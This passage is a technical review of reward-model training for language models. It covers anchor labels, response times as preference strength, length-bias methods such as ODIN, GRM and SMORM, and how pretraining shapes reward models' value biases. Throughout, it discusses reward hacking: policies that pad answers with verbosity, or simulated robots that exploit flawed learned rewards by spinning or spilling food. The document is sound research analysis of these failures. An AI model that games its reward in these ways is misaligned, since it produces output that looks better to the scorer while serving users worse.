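The accuracy scores can't directly show whether these gains came from removing the ambiguity. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number, doesn't change which of two responses has the higher mean. It also doesn't change the predicted probabilities, which the researchers used for their other measures of fit. A Gaussian model with the wrong level and scale would therefore get the same scores on both benchmarks as an otherwise identical model with the right ones.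 Fixing the level and scale could still help indirectly, for example by making training more stable or by changing how the network generalises to new prompts.

The anchors also add another model's judgment. If one response in a pair falls in the top quarter and the other in the middle half, the labels give a second judgment of which is better. With thresholds at the quartiles, two responses with unrelated scores would fall in different groups 62.5% of the time. Responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, so the real share is probably lower, but the labels could still add many comparisons.

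The results in the table partly fit this explanation. All three labelling models were far more accurate than the Bradley-Terry models trained on MultiPref, where the anchors helped most. On HelpSteer2, the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model was already more accurate than both DeepSeek models, and their anchors added at most 1.7 points. On PPE-P, DeepSeek-Flash scored only 57.6%, below the Bradley-Terry model that its anchors did not improve.

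However, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 with DeepSeek-Flash anchors reached 83.8%, two points more than DeepSeek-Flash itself. It also beat the version with anchors from Skywork, a much more accurate labeller. The model may have outperformed its labeller because it combined human comparisons with a second source of judgment, or because its rewards were better identified.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* lacks two controls that could help show whether the gain comes from the anchor labels or from the separate spreads. One is a Bradley-Terry model that receives the same anchor labels but has one fixed spread for all responses. If it improved as much as the Gaussian model did, the separate spreads would not explain the gain. The other is a model trained on the anchor labels alone. The paper's simulations do show that anchors help a network recover the true means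 and spreads, even when many of the anchor labels are wrong, but the labels in those simulations come from the true values.

The labels also don't match what the theorem requires, which is the share of people who find a response acceptable. Skywork gives each response one fixed score, and the DeepSeek models ran at temperature 0, which removes almost all random variation. If a network learned to predict these labels perfectly, a response in the middle group would have q1 = 1 and q2 = 0. Its spread would then be zero, and its mean could lie anywhere between the thresholds. In practice, the network's uncertainty about the labels and the split votes in the comparisons keep the spread above zero, but the resulting spread mixes human disagreement with the difficulty of predicting another model's score. The level and scale also come from the labelling model, so they aren't guaranteed to match what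 people care about. Asking several people whether each response is acceptable, and whether it is excellent, would come much closer to what the theorem requires.

### Response time as a measure of strength

Response times can be recorded without asking people extra questions. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes this pattern by assuming that, while a person compares two responses, evidence builds up noisily at an average rate equal to the reward gap μ = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). The person chooses response 1 when the accumulated evidence reaches a, and response 2 when it reaches −a. The barrier a reflects how cautious the person is.

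Let Y be 1 if the person chooses response 1 and −1 otherwise, and let T be the time they take. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from these standard results:

P(Y = 1) = sigmoid(2aμ), average Y = tanh(aμ), average T = a·tanh(aμ)/μ.

The choices alone therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing the average choice by the average time cancels the tanh terms and leaves μ/a, which is proportional to the reward gap.

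Response times are most useful when the gap is large, because people then choose the better option almost every time and their choices reveal little about the gap's size. With a = 1, a person makes the wrong choice about once in 400 comparisons when the gap is 3, and about once in 160,000 when it is 6. No realistic dataset could distinguish these rates for a single pair, but the average response time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17. If annotators judged a pair with a gap of 3 repeatedly, the formulas in Sawarni and colleagues imply that an estimate from choices alone would have about 34 times the variance of their estimate, which also uses response times.

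An earlier study by Shen Li and colleagues (2024) used the same ratio in a linear bandit. Its algorithm chose which pair to show next and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features. According to Sawarni and colleagues, adding response times made learning much more data-efficient than using choices alone. But the theoretical guarantee applied only as the number of answers to the same question grew, and the pair with the largest gap determined its strength. Preference datasets for language models rarely repeat a question many times.

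With one answer per question, a developer has to train a network to predict the average time t for each pair, and its errors carry over to the reward. Suppose the true gap is 2, so that the average choice is 0.964 and the average time is 0.482. If the network predicts a time that is 10% too long, dividing by it gives a gap of 1.82. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this error with a rough first estimate of the gap, ρ, which can come from the choices alone. Their loss for each answer is

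(Y − (T − t)·ρ − μ·t)²,

which training minimises over μ. The term (T − t)·ρ compensates for most of the error in the predicted time. If ρ is 1.8, itself 10% too low, the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.98. The remaining error is about 1%, because it depends on the product of the two errors.

They tested this loss on linear rewards, on rewards from randomly generated neural networks, and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images. In all three settings, it estimated the reward more accurately than learning from choices alone, and its advantage on linear rewards grew with the size of the reward. However, they simulated every response time with the drift-diffusion model, including those for the images. The experiments therefore show that the method works if the model is right, but not whether the model describes real annotators.

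### What real response times contain

Recorded times also include reading. If reading adds 0.5 units of time to every comparison and nobody subtracts it, the ratio is 0.60 for a gap of 1 and 1.20 for a gap of 3, so the larger gap looks twice as large as the smaller one instead of three times. Sawarni and colleagues treat this delay as known in their main analysis and claim that their loss is not very sensitive to small errors in it. They acknowledge that the delay may depend on the text in language tasks.

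Caution also varies between people. Someone with a barrier of 2 takes longer than someone with a barrier of 1 and makes fewer mistakes. For a gap of 1, the ratio of choice to time is 0.5 for the more cautious person and 1 for the other, while the log-odds of their choices are 4 and 2 respectively. In principle, combining the two measures would give both the gap and the barrier, because their product, 2μ², doesn't depend on the barrier. This would require many answers from each person and a model that fits them well.

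*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids most of these assumptions by using only the order of response times. It groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as those by one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. Training then favours rewards with larger gaps for faster comparisons. The method also places an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, so training favours scoring each preferred response above the rejected one.

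The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a ranking by picking items one at a time, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its gap. Suppose the reward model assigns gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 to two comparisons. If the first was faster, the ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42. If the second was faster, the probability is only 0.17, and training will push the gaps towards the opposite order. When a group has only one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss.

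In simulations where some annotators were faster than others, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% as much data. A method that converted response times directly into reward gaps did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored the differences in speed between annotators.

The advantage disappeared with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, which has annotations from 227 crowdworkers, and repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. Rankings based on response time performed poorly, even though the researchers compared times only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length. They suspect the annotation procedure was the cause, because the recorded time probably includes the time workers spent rating the strength of their preference, judging several separate qualities and justifying their answers.

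Other measures of strength did better. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. However, four votes on one pair are repeated noisy choices, not really a new kind of signal, and the Bradley-Terry baseline used no information about strength. Annotators' own ratings of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Part of the benefit may come from the loss itself, since even random rankings improved accuracy over the main baseline on held-out MultiPref comparisons, but not on RewardBench 2.

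Recording decision times with less noise could well make them more useful, but it would not answer the objection that Whitfill and Slocum raise against choice frequencies. A person may reject one answer for a spelling mistake within a second but need a minute to notice a dangerous dose in another. Ranking by speed would then treat the spelling mistake as the more important difference.

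## Attribute scores and auxiliary tasks when several features explain the same choices

The response an annotator prefers may be longer, better organised and more accurate all at once, and a reward model can fit the choice with any of these features. Knowing how strongly the annotator prefers it doesn't tell us why. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined the role of length in OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Always picking the longer response would match the annotators' choice in 66% of the test pairs, while an ordinary reward model matched it in 70.1%.

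It was right in 86.8% of the pairs where the longer response had won, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where the shorter one had, which is worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to raters who favour long responses. They describe verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice, in which responses grow longer and look more detailed without getting better.

The comparisons don't show whether raters liked length itself or the useful information that long responses often contain. The feedback was misleading if they liked length itself, and ambiguous if they wanted the information. A second training objective can add an outside judgment that length shouldn't count. Other objectives attach separate labels to features such as correctness, or protect features that training on comparisons might damage.

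### Accurate reward models and failing robots

Researchers documented the problem before developers tried these remedies on language models. In their 2022 study of simulated robots, Tien and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could check what a reward model had learned. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which produced runs of very different quality. Labelling every pair among 324 runs gave the 52,326 comparisons mentioned earlier. They fitted a small neural network to these comparisons and trained a new policy on the network's scores.

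| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A bad policy could also result from poor reinforcement learning, so the researchers scored the failing policy and the expert with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher in all three tasks. In the reaching task, it folded its arm and spun, for a learned reward of 45.0 against the expert's 3.4. High speeds were correlated with slightly higher true rewards in the training runs, and the network had learned a small positive weight on speed. Spinning produced speeds far above those in the data, so even a small weight led to a large reward.

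In the reaching task, more comparisons of the same kind didn't help. Going from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% but lowered the resulting policy's true return from −13.3 to −42.7. A larger network brought the learned reward closer to the true reward on states in the training data, but moved it further away on states the trained policy visited. The results were better in a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward no longer clearly scored the worse policy higher.

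Random errors in the labels worsened the problem, even though a simulated annotator who followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs in one test. This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy choices reveal more than noiseless ones, because their result assumes exact choice probabilities for every pair, whereas here each pair had one label.

In the scratching task, performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. More data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs had all failed to produce a working policy. The network could have computed the new input from the positions and forces it already received, but it hadn't learned to do so from comparisons. Attribute labels work on a similar principle, but they train the network to compute the useful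 feature instead of supplying it as an input.

### A separate head for length

*ODIN* uses one network with two output layers, or heads. For each response, the quality head outputs a score r_Q and the length head outputs a score r_L. Training uses ordinary comparisons and each response's token count, which takes no extra effort to collect. The loss has three parts.

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two heads explain the annotators' choices together. The second is

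|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

where corr is the correlation across a batch of responses. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The third part penalises overlap between the two heads' weight vectors, by taking the absolute value of their dot product. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the last two parts trivially, so the method fixes the size of both vectors. After training, developers discard the length head and use only r_Q to train the policy.

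The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, only 0.9 points below the ordinary reward model. But much of the length bias remained. The head was right in 82.4% of the pairs where the longer response had won and 45.4% of those where the shorter one had. Together with the 66% figure, this means it picked the longer response in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

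A near-zero correlation can coexist with this bias because Chen and colleagues compute the correlation across prompts, separately for preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words, the responses to another have 300 and 400, and annotators prefer the longer response both times. Suppose also that a reward model gives each response one point per 100 words, then subtracts 1 point for the first prompt and 3 for the second. Both preferred responses score 1 and both rejected responses score 0, so the score is unrelated to length within each group, although length alone determines which response to a prompt scores higher. The subtracted points are the free constants for each prompt, which don't affect the comparison loss. To produce such scores, a network would have to predict the length of the responses from the prompt, which it could probably do at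 least roughly.

The correlation loss can also penalize a score that measures only correctness, because that score is correlated with length if correct answers tend to be longer. For example, if correctness and length have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrelated score is correctness minus half of length, which ranks a long answer below an equally correct short one. If the two features always occur together, no score can track one without the other. This method, unlike a direct penalty on a known length weight, therefore needs data in which the features sometimes occur separately.

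To test the effect on policies, Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Since GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, the researchers compared policies of similar average length. At nearly every length, policies trained on the quality head did better than the alternatives, including policies trained with an explicit penalty for each token. Eight students also preferred them at all three lengths tested, though the students had instructions to value brevity.

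### Keeping the ability to generate text

A reward model's scoring layer starts with random weights, so its first updates are mostly arbitrary and can distort the features learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps the language model's word-predicting layer and trains it alongside the scoring layer, with both using the same layers beneath them.

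The inputs are the same comparisons, with no extra labels. The loss is

(1 − α) · (comparison loss) + α · (text-generation loss),

where α sets the balance. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss for a preferred response y_w is

−log sigmoid(β · log π(y_w | x)),

where π(y_w | x) is the probability that the word-predicting head gives to the response. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and β is 0.1. Then β · log π is −10 and the loss is almost exactly 10. With α = 0.01 it adds 0.1 to the total, compared with 0.69 for a pair that the reward model can't tell apart. At values like these, the loss behaves like ordinary next-word training with a weight of 0.001. Scoring a response later requires only the reward head.

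Yang and colleagues derive the extra term from a hypothetical policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. They add this policy's gain to the reward model's loss, so that reward functions with more to exploit have a higher loss. Substituting the known formula for the best such policy produces text-generation losses under certain assumptions. But the formula ties the policy to the reward function, whereas GRM only makes the two heads share features, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it resists exploitation.

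The reward models were trained from Gemma 2B, a small open language model, on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They were tested on unfamiliar prompts and responses from two benchmarks, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Training data and method | Held-out Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs, ordinary reward model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
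| 40,000 pairs, GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 pairs, ordinary reward model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 pairs, GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 40,000 pairs, GRM did better on both unfamiliar benchmarks than the ordinary model did with 400,000. A model with frozen pretrained features scored only 63.8% on held-out Unified-Feedback after training on the larger dataset, so the features need to change, but GRM appears to help by limiting how much.

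Because the preferred response is usually both longer and more correct, the text-generation loss can't distinguish whether length or correctness made it better. The method may preserve a good feature that the reward model can then learn to use from the comparisons, but it can't identify which feature the annotators cared about.

For their policy experiments, Yang and colleagues labelled 20,000 pairs with a gold reward model and trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on these labels. In best-of-n sampling with the 7-billion-parameter models, GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary version. GRM also performed well when they flipped 25% of the labels at random. Random flips make every preference look weaker, but they don't favour length over correctness as real annotators might, so this experiment doesn't test misleading feedback.

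### Learning attributes and comparisons together

Attribute scores give more information about why people prefer a response. HelpSteer2, for example, contains about 20,000 responses that people scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) combines such scores with comparisons in a method called SMORM.

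A shared network turns a prompt and response into a list of features f(x, y). One head multiplies these features by weights w_S to give a single score, and another multiplies them by weights W_M to predict each attribute. The loss is

−log sigmoid(w_S · [f(x, y_w) − f(x, y_l)]) + ‖W_M f(x′, y′) − a‖²,

averaged over the data, where a is the list of attribute scores for a response y′ to a prompt x′. The first term uses comparisons and the second uses attribute scores, which may come from different prompts. After training, developers can use the comparison head alone, the average predicted attribute, or the mean of the two. All of these need only one pass through the network.

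If the features were fixed, the two heads would not affect each other, because each term of the loss contains only one head's weights. Joint training therefore helps the comparison head only by changing the shared features. For example, learning to predict correctness could make the network represent it more strongly. In the earlier two-feature calculation with a ridge penalty, doubling a feature's scale raised its share of the score gap from 50% to 80%, and the same could happen to correctness here. But HelpSteer2 also has labels for verbosity, and if training doubled the scale of both features, each would again account for half of the gap.

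Zhang and colleagues tested the method on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. The comparisons came from Skywork80K, which has about 80,000 pairs. The attribute scores came from the HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in Skywork80K, so they added labels but no new text. The reward models were initialized from Gemma 2B, which was also the policy. The policy answered prompts from Unified-Feedback, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on that collection scored the answers. In best-of-n sampling, n ranged from 1 to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 5. The PPO runs had no KL penalty.

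| Reward model | Gold score during PPO | Gold score in best-of-n as n grew |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Separate comparison and attribute models, combined | Rose steadily | Rose, but remained below an ordinary reward model |
| SMORM | Highest of all | Highest of all |

SMORM's comparison head did about as well alone as with the attribute scores averaged in, which suggests that the benefit came through the shared features. When Zhang and colleagues started the reward models from the larger Mistral-7B, neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still had the highest gold scores.

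Another test used GPT-4o to compare answers from policies trained with SMORM and GRM reward models, both based on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. The SMORM policy won 69.5% of the comparisons and lost 30.1%. SMORM had also learned from HelpSteer2's human scores, which GRM didn't receive, so some of SMORM's lead may come from the extra data rather than a better method.

Training on comparisons also improved the attribute head. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, includes pairs of responses that match in style and differ only in content. On these pairs, a model trained only on attributes still predicted differences in complexity, with a variance of 1.29, and it scored the better response only 0.08 higher on helpfulness on average. Joint training reduced the variance to 0.11 and increased the average helpfulness gap to 0.43.

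### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the comparison head does so well alone. Let r_s be its score and r_m the average of the attributes that the other head predicts. Then there are constants c and ε, neither of them negative, such that for every prompt and response

r_m(x, y) ≥ c · r_s(x, y) − ε.

The theorem assumes that the features are bounded, that they vary in every direction in both datasets, and that the attributes are positively related to the comparisons. The last condition depends on how strongly each attribute score rises along the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses. The sum of these values must not be negative, though individual scores can still fall along that direction. If the sum is exactly zero, then c is zero and the bound gives no information about r_s.

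A higher comparison score raises the lower bound on r_m, but not necessarily r_m itself. Suppose c = 0.5 and ε = 2. A response with a comparison score of 4 has an average attribute score (r_m) of at least 0, and one with a comparison score of 2 has at least −1. The averages could be 0 for the first and 3 for the second without violating the theorem, so optimising the comparison score could lower r_m. Moreover, r_m is only the network's prediction, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good response if the attribute head is wrong.

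Since the features are bounded, an inequality of this form would hold for any two heads if ε were large enough, so the bound is informative only when ε is small. The guarantee is weakest where the comparisons are most ambiguous, because the formula for ε contains a factor that grows as the comparisons provide less variation in some direction of feature space. In the correctness and length example, if only 1% of pairs separate the two features, this factor is about seven times what it would be with an even mix. If no pairs separate them, the assumption about variation fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof also takes the features as given and solves for each head separately, so it doesn't show that joint training produces the bound.

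According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the average squared error of both heads when there is plenty of data, because each extra task adds information about the shared parameters. The argument assumes that errors in the attribute labels average out to zero. If the people who scored correctness were impressed by a confident tone, they would score confident responses too high, and more labels would reinforce that error.

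### When the second objective adds its own errors

Attribute labels are scarce, and a model trained on them alone can be poor. An attribute model based on Gemma 2B scored 55.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, which has 20,000 responses scored by humans, and 50.6% when trained on UltraFeedback, which has 240,000 scored by GPT models. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for human labels. But their Mistral-7B model scored higher with UltraFeedback (76.3%) than with HelpSteer2 (66.0%), so neither kind of label is reliably better. When they combined a weak attribute model with a separately trained comparison model, best-of-n results were worse than with the comparison model alone.

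The two losses can also change the features in conflicting ways. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on GRM's text-generation loss from 0.01 to 10 and found that its RewardBench score ranged from about 45% to 65%, always below the ordinary reward model's. Yang and colleagues, however, reported that GRM raised the score from 64.5% to between 66.8% and 69.5% with the same base model and a similar amount of data. The disagreement suggests that GRM is sensitive to details of training. SMORM's score varied less, though its comparison head scored slightly below the ordinary model when the attribute loss had a weight of 10.

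Features that nobody listed remain as ambiguous as before. *ODIN* targets length, so a policy could still exploit bullet points or flattery. HelpSteer2's five attributes don't include tone, so confident answers may get higher correctness scores than they deserve. Tien and colleagues showed how much a missing feature can matter by leaving the food out of the reward model's inputs in the feeding task. The policy learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the inputs included the food.

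The gold reward model used as the judge is also trained on preference data and may share that data's bias towards length. If so, it would give low scores to a policy that had correctly stopped padding its answers. This could account for some of *ODIN*'s poor results in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which, unlike Chen and colleagues', didn't hold length fixed. Zhang and colleagues also report that training on the ordinary reward model raised only complexity and verbosity, while training on SMORM raised all five attributes. But SMORM's own attribute head measured these changes, so they are not independent evidence of better answers.

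### Edited pairs and checklists

Developers can also change the comparisons themselves through counterfactual augmentation, which adds edited responses that differ from the originals in a chosen feature. For example, a developer might pad a short wrong answer with empty sentences and label the two versions as equally good. Like the ties described earlier, this pair pushes the weight on length towards zero.

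This works only if the edit changes nothing else. If the padding also makes the answer sound more polished, the label determines only the sum of the weights on length and polish. A weight of 1 on length and −1 on polish would fit the label as well as a weight of zero on both.

A cheaper technique is to take a good answer to one prompt and use it as the rejected answer to another. Both answers in the new pair are likely to be long and well written, so style probably doesn't explain the label. But a reward model could use relevance instead, learning to reject off-topic answers while still preferring long wrong answers to short correct ones. According to Chen and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues (2023) tried this technique, along with balancing the lengths in the data and filtering pairs by confidence, but these changes either lowered the reward model's accuracy or left a substantial correlation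 with length.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses augmentation more systematically, to learn preferences that don't depend on such artifacts. Zhang and colleagues object that the extra pairs considerably increase the compute needed for training, and that it isn't clear how to augment data that has several attribute scores per response. They also argued in 2025 that RRM's effect on reward hacking during policy training still needed testing.

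Rubric-based rewards replace the fixed list of attributes with a checklist for each prompt. For a question about a painkiller, the checklist might give 5 points for the correct maximum dose, 3 for naming a dangerous interaction and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. A judge, usually a language model, checks each item, and the reward is the total. A long, confident answer with the wrong dose loses 5 points however well it reads, so the checklist separates correctness from style even if the two always occur together in the preference data. However, the reward covers only the items on the list, so an answer that meets all three criteria and also recommends a harmful second drug would still get all 10 points.

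## What the pretrained model decides where the preference data are silent

A reward model scores any response, including the many that no comparison, attribute label or checklist covers. Those scores depend heavily on the language model the developers started from, whose weights act as a prior by making some reward functions easier to learn than others. Developers can also choose a prior deliberately, such as a preference for simple reward functions, but they usually pick a base model for its performance rather than its effect on rewards.

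### How a comparison changes the score of an unseen response

An ordinary, or explicit, reward model gives a response the score u · h, where h lists the features that the network computes from the prompt and response (its hidden representation) and u holds the scoring layer's weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. They make the simplifying assumption that only u changes. Let h_w and h_l be the representations of the preferred and rejected responses. The step adds a small multiple of h_w − h_l to u, so the score of a new response with representation h_new changes by

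η · g · h_new · (h_w − h_l),

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice.

In this formula, the change in the new response's score depends only on how much its representation overlaps with the difference between the two training responses' representations, not on its wording. The pretrained network fixed that overlap before reward training began. If the overlap is zero, the score does not change. Over any number of steps, training moves u only in directions along which some pair differed.

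The part of u that never moves is random in a new scoring layer, so only the overlaps can carry a systematic preference over from pretraining. Suppose the comparisons push u two units in a direction that roughly represents warm, considerate answers, and no pair concerns love or freedom. In model A, the word "love" has an overlap of 0.6 with this direction and "freedom" has 0.3, so training raises their scores by 1.2 and 0.6. In model B the overlaps are reversed, so "freedom" gains more. Both models could fit the comparisons equally well.

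In practice, training also changes the layers beneath the scoring layer, which adds terms to the formula. Some change is necessary, since Yang and colleagues found that a reward model with frozen features did much worse. But when Razin and colleagues trained all the weights, their results still matched the predictions of the simplified analysis.

### One preference dataset, five pretraining runs

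To isolate the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, an open language model design from Google, with five random seeds at each of three sizes. The seed determined the initial weights and which part of the same web corpus the model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The researchers then had each model choose the best of 16 responses to a prompt. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same response on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. Random choices would agree 6% of the time.

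| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy (± standard deviation) | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, shared pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 45% | 70% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 40% | 57% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 41% | 62% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 41% | 58% |
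| Assistant, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 44% | 55% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time at every size. Two of the 16 may be almost equally good, so the scores better show how much these disagreements matter. When the largest models selected the best of 64 summaries, the average score they assigned rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the selected one. Other models with the same pretraining gave the selected summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, which preserves about three quarters of the gain. Some drop from 2.88 is inevitable because the same model selected and scored the summaries, but the further drop from 2.63 to 2.35 comes from pretraining.

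The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. The preference data stayed the same, but the policy's summaries became less like the ones annotators had compared.

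These results show that a developer who applies D'Amour and colleagues' test of comparing repeated training runs, but repeats only the fine-tuning, will underestimate how much the preference data leave open. Repeating the pretraining as well reveals more of this ambiguity, which is also why ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs work better than ensembles from a single run. Even then, the models can agree and still be wrong. All five pretraining runs used the same architecture and corpus, and Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that the resulting reward models shared.

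### Word preferences that follow the base model

Unlike random seeds, base models from different companies might differ systematically, because their makers used different data and methods. In 2025, Brian Christian and his colleagues compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. They used each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

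In a later, larger study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and ranked words by the scores they received. The words came from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The first list covers two broad kinds of value: agency, which concerns individual goals (e.g. "success" and "capability"), and communion, which concerns relationships (e.g. "love" and "friends").

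The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did in response to positive prompts, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for negative prompts. The reversal is important because a reward model that simply gave certain words high scores would favour them for both kinds of prompt. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect.

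The Gemma and Llama reward models differ only in degree, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The second list covers five moral themes, and its results are less clear. On positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction whether the prompt was for the best thing or the worst, so they may have more to do with the words than with values.

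The design has two weaknesses. The prompts combine three adjectives, three superlatives and three ways of asking for a single word, so they are really two questions in 27 wordings each. They show that the result holds when the questions are reworded, but not that it extends to other subjects. Model family and size are also confounded in the sample, because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion.

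### The same difference in the language models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they were built from should show the same ones. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first list. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed on negative prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed this. An ordinary reward model lacks the language model's word-predicting layer, so the preference must reach it through the layers beneath.

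The researchers also treated the difference in log-probability between two language models as a reward, using the reward formula from direct preference optimisation (DPO). If π_1 is Gemma and π_2 is Llama, then log π_2(y | x) − log π_1(y | x) is, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw difference can give high scores to junk words that neither model would ever produce. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores 6.9, while a word that goes from 20% to 50% scores only 0.92. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first score to almost nothing and the second to 0.32. To test this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and all ten then appeared at the top of the ranking.

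With Gemma 2 2B as the starting point and Llama 3.2 3B as the target, "Freedom" scored highest as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), so model size does not explain the difference between the families.

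The gap between the two words also tended to grow with model size. The measure gives more weight to likely words, so the gap would also grow if larger models put more of their probability on a single answer, even if their values were no stronger.

### How far preference data reduce the difference

The ten public reward models came from several developers, who used different data and methods. To control for this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

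On the Skywork data, the difference between the two models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 steps, then stayed about the same. Both models' scores shifted towards the other's. The Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama reward model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

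This movement means that the comparisons contained some evidence about agency and communion, enough to shift both models but not enough to override their starting points. The researchers conclude that it takes around 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama, and that the source of the comparisons matters little. They trained their reward models with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might have removed more of the difference, or removed it sooner.

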